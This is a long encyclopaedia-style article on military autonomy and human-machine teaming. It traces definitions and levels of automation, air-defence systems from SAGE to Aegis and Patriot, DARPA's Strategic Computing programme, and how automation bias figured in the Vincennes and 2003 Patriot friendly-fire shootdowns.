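# Military human-machine teaming and autonomy: doctrine, machine-speed operations and reliance on autonomous systems

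## What autonomy, teaming and machine speed mean

Military human-machine teaming is the division of a task between people and machines that adjust to each other while they carry it out. A fighter pilot who directs several uncrewed aircraft works in such a team. Under a wider definition, an intelligence analyst whose software marks vehicles in hours of drone video does too. Armed forces have handed tasks to machines at least since the Second World War, when German submarines fired torpedoes that steered themselves towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Since about 2014, several armed forces have declared that their research and doctrine aim for teaming and the faster decisions they expect from it. The dispute is about the risk that people who cannot check a machine's output in the time available may rely on it more than its record warrants, so that its errors directly affect the use of force.

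### Autonomy belongs to functions

FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of a US Federal Aviation Administration design standard, defines automation, the older word, as a device's independent performance of a function that a human used to carry out. Autonomy is a system's ability to carry out a function without human input once someone has activated it. These definitions overlap almost entirely, and people who distinguish the two words usually do so by complexity. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, describe the common scale, which has no clear boundaries between its grades. "Automatic" devices, such as toasters and trip-wire mines, respond in a simple, mechanical way. "Automated" ones follow more elaborate rules, and some writers reserve "autonomous" for machines whose behaviour nobody can determine directly from their code.

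In 2016 the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the US secretary of defense, set a stricter test. According to its study, as quoted by Cougaar Software, autonomy results from delegating a decision to an entity that is allowed to act within specific boundaries, and an autonomous system must be able to compose and select its own courses of action. A mine passes the simpler test but fails this one. The simpler test is more useful for questions of control, because a machine's sophistication reveals little about who makes the decision. A crude thermostat controls the heating in an empty house without supervision, while a very capable computer may do nothing until its user presses a key.

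However autonomy is defined, the term applies to a function and only loosely to a whole machine. A self-driving car navigates autonomously, but a passenger chooses its destination. Scharre and Horowitz add that a mine and a toaster both work without a human once activated but differ in the task they perform. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) had already urged the US defence department to stop treating autonomy as an intrinsic property of a vehicle. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), sorts the subject by function: mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability (working with other systems) and the monitoring of a system's own condition.

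### In, on and out of the loop

Selecting and attacking a target is the function that matters most, and writers classify human control over it by the human's position relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. Suppose the cameras on South Korea's robotic sentry gun for the border with the North detect a person walking towards the fence. With a human in the loop, the gun tracks the person and alerts an operator, but fires only if the operator authorises the shot. With a human on the loop, the gun fires by itself unless the operator, who is watching, stops it. With a human out of the loop, the gun fires and nobody can stop it.

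It is unclear which of these describes the actual gun. Scharre and Horowitz found some sources reporting that it has a supervised mode in which it can open fire by itself, and others reporting that a person must authorise it to fire. An observer could not tell by looking at the gun, since the barrel and cameras would be the same either way.

Weapons with a human on the loop were already common in 2015, when Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing them to defend against missiles, rockets and aircraft. They knew of only one operational loitering munition with the human out of the loop, the Israeli Harpy, which searches a wide area and dives into enemy radars that no person has individually selected.

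The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" can overstate how much a human knows or controls. An operator on the loop of a fast defensive system may be unable to prevent the first wrong shot and can only shut the system down before the next. In air combat beyond visual range, a pilot cannot see the other aircraft and relies on radar data, identification signals and a general grasp of the situation. The pilot still counts as in the loop because they chose the target, even if the missile cannot be recalled after launch. US policy avoids these terms. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", wording that Scharre (2023) noted had survived a revision unchanged. Horowitz (2025) stresses in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the policy does not require a human in the loop.

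### Ten levels and four functions

A finer scale came from underwater engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers might jointly control remote vehicles with mechanical arms. In the same period a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was programming a laboratory arm to take a nut off a bolt. The arm turned the nut, pulled, measured the resistance and repeated the sequence until the nut came free, and the operator could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick. Sheridan and Verplank arranged such divisions of labour in ten levels:

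1. The person makes the whole decision and gives it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer works out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it.
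7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and itself determines whether to report.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it.

Roughly, a human is in the loop up to level 5, on it at level 6 and out of it from level 7. If an inattentive operator does nothing, the weapon holds its fire at level 5 but shoots at level 6.

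A single level of automation cannot describe a machine that does several things, so in 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed grading four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be highly automated in one function and much less so in another, such as a drone that flies itself but fires only on command.

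| Function | Flying the route | Attacking a target |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Instruments feed position and height to the flight computer | The operator points the camera, and software keeps it on a moving vehicle |
| Analysing it | The computer works out drift and remaining fuel | Software marks possible vehicles, and the operator identifies them |
| Choosing | The computer picks a way around bad weather | The operator selects the target and decides whether to fire |
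| Acting | The autopilot steers | The missile leaves on the operator's command, then homes by itself |

Whether this drone is autonomous depends on the task. In flight, it is near the top of the scale on all four functions. In the attack, it is high on the last function, in the middle on the first two, and near the bottom on choosing.

In 2012 the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to abandon "levels of autonomy", including scales with separate grades. The Board argued that the scales focused designers on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator. It said they also implied that a vehicle could stay at one level for a whole mission, whereas the sensible division of work changes between take-off, search and attack, and differs between the person steering one vehicle and the commander planning for many. The Board wanted designers to state their trade-offs openly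 instead. For example, software that gives more precise results in situations its designers understood may become brittle, meaning that it fails abruptly in situations they did not foresee.

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with technical systems, also question models of this type. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber, another researcher in the field, that the models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions differ from what happens in real ones. The ten levels are still useful for describing who decides what, but there is much weaker support for using them to predict how well a crew will perform.

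### Decision support, autonomous weapons and teams

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or courses of action, which a person accepts or rejects. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s and says that early ones ran on intricate decision trees, while developers now increasingly train them on data. An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it. That person may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish outlet Anews explained in a November 2026 account of the Geneva negotiations on such weapons. With decision support, someone has at least seen the target as an entry on a list. Neither kind of system has to contain AI.

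Wood and colleagues distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support software because an objection to one often does not apply to the other. For example, the worry that a weapon might strike unapproved targets does not apply to software that cannot fire. But the way decision-support software frames the options can distort judgment, and critics doubt that people who rely on it still meaningfully control the outcome. If an officer has neither the time nor the independent information to test a recommendation, the attack follows from the software's output almost as directly as it would from an autonomous weapon, even though the officer is formally in the loop.

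Teaming requires a person and a machine to adjust to each other during a task. A homing missile is only a capable tool because, although it corrects its own course, it and the pilot do not adjust to each other after launch. Researchers who design software teammates say the person must be able to observe what the machine is doing and intends to do, predict its actions well enough to plan around them, and redirect it during the task. An uncrewed aircraft that reports a failing sensor, proposes to swap roles with another aircraft and changes its plan when the pilot objects would meet all three conditions.

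Armed forces and their advisers define teaming differently. In crewed-uncrewed teaming, a crewed vehicle directs or works with uncrewed ones. The US Army's aviation centre has defined this as the synchronised use of soldiers, vehicles, robots and sensors, with no reference to mutual adjustment. A NATO standard grades such arrangements by how much control a crew has over a drone through a data link, so plain remote control can receive a high grade.

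*Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (Nurkin and Siegel, 2023), a paper for the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, lists four elements of teaming: humans, machines with some agency, the interactions between them, and their interfaces. Nurkin and Siegel observe that most people picture the "loyal wingman", a relatively cheap uncrewed aircraft that flies ahead of a piloted one, and they urge the Pentagon to also count software with no physical body. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, a guide from the London defence institute RUSI, lists human-machine collaboration and human-machine teaming as separate capabilities. A force that announces it has adopted teaming may therefore mean anything from a drone on a data link to an image-sorting program.

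### The targeting cycle and the argument for speed

The targeting cycle is the series of steps from finding a possible target to assessing the result of an attack. US forces use six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose an enemy truck-mounted rocket launcher is moving through woodland. A drone's camera picks up something that could be a launcher (find). Analysts identify it and pinpoint its location (fix), and a sensor keeps it in view in case it drives off (track). Staff officers match a weapon to it and check for civilians and friendly troops nearby, and a commander approves or refuses the attack (target). If the attack is approved, an artillery battery fires (engage). Analysts then use the drone's camera to see whether the launcher survived, and if it did, the cycle resumes (assess).

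Machines can take over part of each step. Scharre and Horowitz list tracking, identifying and prioritising targets, timing the shot, homing and detonation among the tasks that militaries have already automated in some weapons. As software speeds up more of these tasks, the remaining human steps take up a larger share of the total time. Suppose that finding and identifying the launcher takes 30 minutes and the commander's approval takes five. If software cuts the 30 minutes to one, the approval takes up most of the cycle and becomes the bottleneck.

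The case for saving those minutes comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot. Boyd described combat as a repeated loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Orienting means fitting new observations into an understanding of the situation. Both sides run through the loop at once, and the side that finishes sooner changes the situation while the other is still working out its response to the previous one. The slower side's actions therefore fit the facts less and less. Wood and colleagues place decision-support software in the first three stages, where it sorts raw intelligence, assembles a picture from scattered data, and generates and ranks options. In its 2016 study, the Defense Science Board counted rapid decision-making among the operational problems that autonomy could ease.

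In Boyd's argument, speed helps only when a force's orientation is sound. A force that misreads the situation and acts sooner makes its mistake sooner and has less time to notice it. The Board's 2012 report identified a related danger in automated planning, where efficiency gains can lock a force into the wrong plan.

Machine speed is a pace at which a person cannot review each decision before it takes effect, which makes this trade unavoidable. A ship under attack from several missiles at once can face this pace within seconds. A headquarters can reach it more slowly, when recommendations arrive faster than its officers can examine them. The incoming missiles set the pace for the ship, but the headquarters has at least some choice about how many recommendations to act on.

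### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

People who work with such systems can rely on them too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, even against contrary evidence. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission and errors of commission, and experiments have produced both in professional pilots. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, a radar operator might overlook an approaching aircraft that is plainly on the screen because the software has not flagged it. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output. For example, an operator might accept the software's labeling of an airliner as hostile even though its height and course suggest otherwise.

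Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output even though it is more reliable than one's own judgment. An analyst who has seen a recognition program mistake a tractor for a tank may ignore the program from then on, even if the analyst makes that mistake more often. In 2012 the Defense Science Board was worried mainly about distrust. It listed operators' lack of trust that unmanned systems would work as intended among the obstacles to their wider use, and recommended training to build trust. Such training helps only if the system deserves the trust; otherwise it leads operators to rely on the system too much.

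Overreliance, a broader term than automation bias, means depending on a system more than its performance, or the user's ability to check it, justifies. Automation bias is one cause, but a crew without that bias can also become overreliant because it has lost the skill to do the job by hand or because its commanders have left it no time to look at anything except the machine's answer.

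## Automatic air defence and the first military AI programme, 1958–1993

Armed forces automated air and missile defence before other kinds of fighting, mainly because an attack from the air leaves little time to respond. The task also suited early computers, because radar supplies distance, direction and speed as numbers, and an object flying fast and low over open sea towards a warship is almost always a weapon. Recognising a tank among trees, by contrast, was far beyond any computer of the 1950s.

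### How much time a missile leaves

The curve of the Earth hides a sea-skimming missile from radar until it is close. A radar 15 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 25 kilometres away. If the speed of sound (Mach 1) is 340 metres per second, a missile at Mach 0.9 arrives about 82 seconds after detection, and one at Mach 2.5 arrives after about 29 seconds.

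The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. Suppose they want to hit the attacker 5 kilometres out, and their missile, which also averages Mach 2.5, takes about six seconds to get there. Suppose the radar also needs ten seconds to confirm that the echo is real.

| | Attacker at Mach 0.9 | Attacker at Mach 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to impact | 82 s | 29 s |
| Latest moment to launch, counted from detection | 59 s | 18 s |
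| Time left for a decision after confirming the track | 49 s | 8 s |
| Time the attacker takes to cover the last 1.5 km | 4.9 s | 1.8 s |

An officer has time to ask a question and wait for the answer when facing the slower missile, but has eight seconds against the faster one. If the defensive missile misses, the faster missile is six seconds from the hull. When several missiles arrive together, the crew has to make all its decisions in the same few seconds, and can keep up only by deciding beforehand what the system may shoot at.

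### SAGE, Phalanx and Aegis

The US Air Force built the first large automated air defence, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), against Soviet bombers and opened its first control centre in 1958. Before SAGE, people telephoned radar sightings to a headquarters and marked them on a board, but a bomber flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres a minute, so the air picture went out of date as they worked. In SAGE, radar stations sent their data over telephone lines to room-filling computers, which joined successive echoes into tracks. Operators compared the tracks with known flight plans, selected a suspicious one by pointing a light-sensitive gun at the screen, and assigned a fighter or missile to it. The computer then calculated the interception point and could radio steering commands directly to a fighter's autopilot. The computers did most of the data gathering and calculation,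 while people still identified the aircraft and decided whether to attack.

Phalanx, a gun that the US Navy brought into service in 1980, skips those human steps when the crew sets it to automatic. It is a ship's last defence against missiles that get past its other defences. A single mount carries a search radar, a tracking radar and a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun, which in its early versions fired about 50 rounds a second. The search radar finds an approaching object, and the computer checks whether its speed and path make it a threat. The tracking radar then follows both the target and the gun's bullets, and the computer corrects the aim by the distance between them. Phalanx has no equipment for telling friend from foe, so its safety depends on the narrow conditions for firing and on a crew that switches it to automatic only when nothing friendly is likely to fly at the ship.

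Aegis, which first went to sea on an American cruiser in 1983, covers a much larger area. It combines radar, computers, displays and guided missiles, and can follow many aircraft at once, including airliners. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how the crew can hand over more and more of the work to the system. With manual identification, a sailor judges each radar track by its position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to an identification signal, then labels it friendly, unknown or hostile. The crew can instead activate rules, which the Navy calls "doctrine", that make the system send identification signals, assign labels or remove false tracks such as weather clutter. Under a setting called Auto SM, named after the ship's Standard Missile, the system also picks out threatening targets and alerts the crew, who must launch the missile themselves.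 Under Auto-Special, it fires at anything that meets the set conditions unless someone stops it.

The change from Auto SM to Auto-Special moves the person from in the loop to on the loop. Officers also make the main decision earlier, when they choose the conditions for firing without knowing exactly what the radar will detect. The US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, has a similar range of modes. Kahn and colleagues found that the Army preferred to run Patriot automatically, while the Navy trained Aegis crews to make decisions themselves and expect equipment faults. The crew of the cruiser Vincennes had that training when it shot down an airliner in 1988.

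### DARPA's plan for machines that adapt

All three systems followed rules that engineers had written for attacks they expected. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's office for high-risk research, proposed to remove that limit in *Strategic Computing* (1983). The paper supported its case with a story from a recent war in which both sides had the same radar, which was supposed to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre. One side sent its aircraft in groups of four, which split up in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar's computer aimed at the middle of the group, jittered and lost all four. The troops could see what was wrong but could not change the program, so engineers at home had to write new software and fly it out, which took several days.

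DARPA's remedy was the expert system, a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as rules of the form "if this is the case, do that". Such a program could list the rules behind a conclusion, and its users could change those rules without rewriting the rest of the program. DARPA argued that without expert systems, faster weapons would leave commanders with more information than they could absorb. It thought the country would probably have to rely almost completely on automated systems in the extreme case of defence against nuclear missiles.

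DARPA chose three demonstrations to connect the research to military needs. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, a manager named Kelly helped pick projects that the new computing research could plausibly support and that would interest the armed services.

The autonomous land vehicle was to scout up to 50 kilometres across country at speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour. It would plan a route from a digital map, recognise landmarks, avoid obstacles and report what it found. DARPA estimated that the navigation software needed about 6,500 rules and had to perform 7,000 rule applications a second, when existing systems managed 50 to 100. The vision software needed 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, between 250 and more than 3,000 times the 30 to 40 million that the most powerful conventional computers of the day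 could perform. The computers also had to fit in the vehicle and weigh no more than about 230 kilograms.

The Pilot's Associate was closer to what armed forces now call teaming. It was meant to talk with a fighter pilot, monitor the aircraft's systems for early signs of failure, and take over routine tasks the pilot had approved in advance. Each pilot would train their own copy, for example by telling it to reset the controls to a preferred sensitivity if the wing was damaged.

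The naval battle-management system was meant to help the commander of an aircraft-carrier group. It would rank guesses about the enemy's intentions, suggest courses of action, simulate their likely results and explain its recommendations. After the commander chose one, it would write and distribute the orders and compare events with its forecast. DARPA expected it to need 20,000 rules.

DARPA planned to spend $50 million in 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986, for a total of about $600 million over the first five years. More than half of the first three years' money was for general computing technology, and less than a fifth was for the three demonstrations.

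### What the programme delivered, and its critics

In 1985 the vehicle followed about a kilometre of road at walking pace, far below the planned speed. Even so, the National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) credited it with the next major advance in outdoor autonomous movement. Before then, depth perception from paired cameras had required too much computing, and laser rangefinders had been too slow. The Pilot's Associate ran in simulators but did not enter service in a fighter. The naval project gave the Pacific Fleet's headquarters useful software for tracking which ships were ready for duty, but it was much narrower in scope than the adviser DARPA had described.

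The programme's structure caused part of the difficulty. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military affairs, describes it as a pyramid, with microelectronics at the bottom, applications in the middle and AI at the top. Progress in each layer was supposed to support the layer above, and the plan depended on enormous gains in speed from computers with many processors working in parallel. A vehicle that needs vision, planning and fast hardware cannot work until all three are ready.

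Support for AI within DARPA also weakened. The encyclopaedia article *Strategic Computing Initiative* recounts that Schwarz, a DARPA manager, wanted the agency to "surf" on the most promising technologies instead of "dog paddle", and did not believe AI was the next wave. Funding shifted towards high-performance computing, where the initiative had made considerable progress, and the programme ended in 1993. Researchers largely went back to treating vision, speech and planning as separate problems.

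Critics had objected to the aim itself from the start. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group of American computer scientists, argued in 1984 that the planned systems would fail in situations their designers had not foreseen. War produces many such situations, and nobody can test a system under the actual conditions of a future battle. Better hardware would not help, because a faster computer would still apply unsuitable rules. CPSR also feared that faith in intelligent machines would lead governments to let them make decisions that people ought to make, including decisions about nuclear weapons.

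The argument soon extended to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles. Jacky's *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* collects articles from 1985 to 1987, some from CPSR's newsletter. One article explained to general readers why software would be a serious problem for the shield. Another reported on a debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between four prominent computer scientists about the shield's computing.

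DARPA and CPSR agreed that existing computers coped badly with surprise. DARPA believed that expert systems would cope better because people could correct them quickly, and its radar story partly supports that belief. Rules that troops could edit might have cut the repair from days to hours. But somebody first had to notice the radar failing and work out why, and a defence against nuclear missiles might not get a second attempt. DARPA also reported that commanders were especially worried about how autonomous systems would behave in the transition from peace to fighting, when the rules for using force can change quickly. The initiative never fielded a weapon that could have tested either side's claim. The Vincennes, which carried an Aegis system, did go through a transition from peace to fighting, and its captain made the decision to fire.

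### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes shot down an Iranian Airbus over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. American warships were in the Persian Gulf to escort tankers during the Iran–Iraq War. After an Iraqi attack on the frigate Stark in 1987, the US government had made clear to its captains that they need not wait for an attacker to fire first. On the morning of the shootdown, the Vincennes was already in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats. When one of its two main guns jammed, the ship turned at 30 knots to aim the other, so sharply that books and loose equipment fell off the consoles.

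Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation, and a Navy laboratory used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the encounter second by second. Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, compared this reconstruction with the crew's memories, and the two differed on nearly every important point.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the Vincennes reported afterwards |
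|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing throughout, to 12,950 feet at missile launch | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | 445 knots |
| Identification signal | Mode III, code 6760, which the control tower had assigned | Mode III, code 6675, and Mode II, code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

The error began with the identification signal. A ship can send a radio query to an aircraft, whose equipment replies with a coded number. Civilian and military aircraft both reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft reply in Mode II. The Airbus took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Soon afterwards, the sailor responsible for identification saw a Mode II reply on a separate indicator. That indicator searched a fixed band of distances, which he had set on the airport and would have had to move by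 hand to keep querying the Airbus. The reviewing commander, General George Crist, thought the reply could plausibly have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because layers of air over the warm sea were carrying radio signals unusually far.

The sailor announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit. Another crew member labelled the track "F-14" on the large screens shared by the captain and his senior officers. One officer stood up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and Captain Will Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. Rogers had told his superiors he would fire at 20 nautical miles, but he held fire at that distance because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the supposed fighter. The Vincennes kept sending warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies but received no answer.

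When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, the sailor who coordinated tactical information began to report that it was descending and speeding up. He repeated this whenever the circuit was free, eventually shouting, because he feared that the officers had forgotten the aircraft during the gun battle. His own console would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence passed the reports on without looking at the numbers on his console. Rogers fired when the aircraft was 10 nautical miles away.

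About seven minutes had passed between the first radar contact and the decision, many times longer than a sea-skimming missile allows. But Rogers had known of the threat for only three minutes and 40 seconds, and had spent most of that time on the speedboats. The large screens could not show altitude, so he would have had to read it from a small numerical display, which he normally left to operators he considered better trained for it.

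Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he received, and that nobody had been negligent. He added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. The commanders who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. Crist thought the last of them "may have been pivotal" and issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that they were decisive, since an attacker could still have struck from the Airbus's altitude. He placed the main responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered Crist's letter withdrawn.

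The crew's mistaken account had also reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had at first told the public that the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its normal air corridor. The inquiry contradicted all three claims.

### Too much trust or too little

Some researchers now cite the Vincennes as a case in which the crew rejected a machine's correct identification. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, and they attribute the mistake to a bias against automation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the case as its example of the harm algorithm aversion can do.

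The Navy's record does not support that description. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this was left to human judgment. When the track left the coast, it was labelled "unknown, assumed enemy", a label a sailor had assigned. The Aegis data included good evidence of an airliner, namely the steady climb and the Mode III code, but the system produced no identification that the crew could have rejected. The air-defence adviser did not describe any distrust of the computer either. He told the inquiry that he had believed the people around him because he had worked with them and knew they were reliable.

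The opposite reading, that the crew trusted the system too much, fits the beginning of the encounter better than the end. The identification operator accepted the indicator's Mode II reply without checking which aircraft had sent it. When a colleague queried the Airbus again, he received only a Mode III reply, but the F-14 label stayed. That resembles an error of commission. The large screen then displayed a human guess in the same way as measured data. But trust in the system cannot explain the reports that the aircraft was descending, because the system showed it climbing.

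Navy medical officers suggested that those reports came from "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is certain of what is happening may misperceive whatever does not fit. Intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and the ship was already under fire. Scenario fulfilment explains the evidence better than either theory about trust in machines, though it was diagnosed after the event. Investigators could not recover what Rogers and his two closest advisers had selected on their consoles. Several sailors remembered 7,800 feet, a height the system recorded only after the missiles had struck, so some of them may have mixed up what they saw before and after the strike.

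The frigate Sides, which was about 18 nautical miles away and did not have Aegis, offers a partial comparison. It followed the same aircraft on its own radar. Its crew saw the Airbus climb, some of them took it for a commercial flight, and its captain judged it no threat. His task was easier because the aircraft was going to pass his ship instead of flying towards it, and he was not manoeuvring in a gun battle.

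According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Carlucci then announced modified displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. After trying a partial reconstruction of the shootdown on a mock-up of the system, Crowe thought the captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest. Among other things, he asked the Navy to examine whether the large screen could show "ascending" or "descending" beside an aircraft.

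## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the study of overreliance

The crew of the Vincennes fired at an airliner even though their system showed it climbing. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American soldiers shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, because their Patriot system wrongly showed enemy missiles. In a third case, an American fighter attacked a Patriot battery. Researchers still use the two shootdowns to study overreliance in armed forces.

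A Patriot battery has a command station, a radar and launchers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, two operators watch a digital map of the sky on which icons mark each object as friend, foe or unknown. The Defense Science Board (2005) noted in its review of Patriot's performance that the batteries' task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal, but they were not assigned to shoot at aircraft.

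### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The crew of a Patriot battery, watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification query and received no reply. The track met every criterion for a hostile missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the interceptor killed both men in the Tornado.

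The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) presents an RAF board of inquiry's findings on why the system displayed that symbol. The software classified objects partly by their flight profile and partly by whether they answered identification queries. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

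The Tornado had a transponder that should have answered the query in an encrypted code, Mode 4. It had passed a check on the ground, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler code, Mode 1, which the battery had not loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power would presumably not have answered in Mode 1 either.

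The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. Nobody was disciplined. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the battery's programming, rules, training, isolation or identification procedures. The British account is more convincing, because a failed transponder explains why the Tornado did not identify itself but not why the software labelled it a missile.

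### The F/A-18 and the F-16

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy over central Iraq as he flew his F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported the military's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all made the same mistake.

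*Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial copy of an NBC story on NBC News Clone, describes the sequence of events. Both batteries told the command centre that they had detected an incoming missile. The centre ordered the battery that seemed to be under attack to get ready to launch, and two interceptors were then launched. Soldiers violated the procedures for that order, but the published summary gave no details of the violation and did not explain why the batteries had misidentified the aircraft. White's father said Navy officials had told him that his son saw the two launches and tried to evade the interceptors, but had less than ten seconds.

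The command centre had longer, though probably not much. A ballistic missile fired from 150 kilometres away lands after about three minutes, if one ignores air resistance, and the radar uses part of that time to detect and classify it. Two batteries with the same software can make the same error about the same aircraft, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two different kinds of sensor, though under such time pressure it would look like confirmation.

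Crews had seen false missile tracks before. In *Blue On Blue*, a Dallas television investigation, Riggs (2004) asked whether chronic faults in the newly upgraded system had contributed to White's death. In remarks preserved in the AI Incident Database, Riggs describes screens that showed missiles where nothing was flying or labelled American aircraft as missiles. He was in a command post when a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting at the crew not to shoot.

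The F-16 case happened between the two shootdowns, about 30 miles south of Najaf. *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces* (2003), citing the Washington Post, reports that a Patriot radar apparently locked on to the fighter and the battery prepared to fire. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which destroyed the radar dish but hurt no one. According to the Defense Science Board's summary, the battery was "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". So the pilot, like the Patriot crews, fired in self-defence on a friendly unit that seemed about to attack.

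### Why a good classifier can be wrong most of the time

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The Board attributed the friendly fire partly to Mode 4, which performed very poorly. Many exercises had already exposed the problem, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It also found that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft shared far less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". It criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, which would suit heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a war in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

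The Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1 (more precisely, about 4,560 to 1). Suppose a classifier recognises every enemy missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. For every missile it detected, it would also wrongly flag four friendly flights, so only one in five of the alarms the crew saw would be real.

In general, if the classifier recognises a share *s* of missiles and wrongly flags a share *f* of friendly flights, and there are *r* friendly flights for each missile, the share of alarms that are real is *s* / (*s* + *r* × *f*). With *s* at 100 per cent, the result depends heavily on how many friendly aircraft are flying:

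| Friendly flights wrongly flagged | Real alarms with 4,000 friendly flights per missile | Real alarms with one friendly flight per missile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 71% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 96% | 99.999% |

Training a crew to trust the system makes sense under the conditions in the last column, which resemble the heavy missile attack that Patriot's designers had in mind. Over Iraq, a crew with the same training and the same software, with its error rate of one in 1,000, would be wrong four times out of five.

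These figures illustrate the problem and are not estimates of Patriot's error rate. A single flight could pass within range of many batteries, and the Board thought the number of possible observations ran into the millions. With two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce two misidentifications. The chance that an alarm was real also changed from hour to hour, and was higher just after a confirmed Iraqi launch than on a quiet night. Still, the Board's summary describes eleven engagements, nine of missiles and two of friendly aircraft, so about 18 per cent of those were mistakes.

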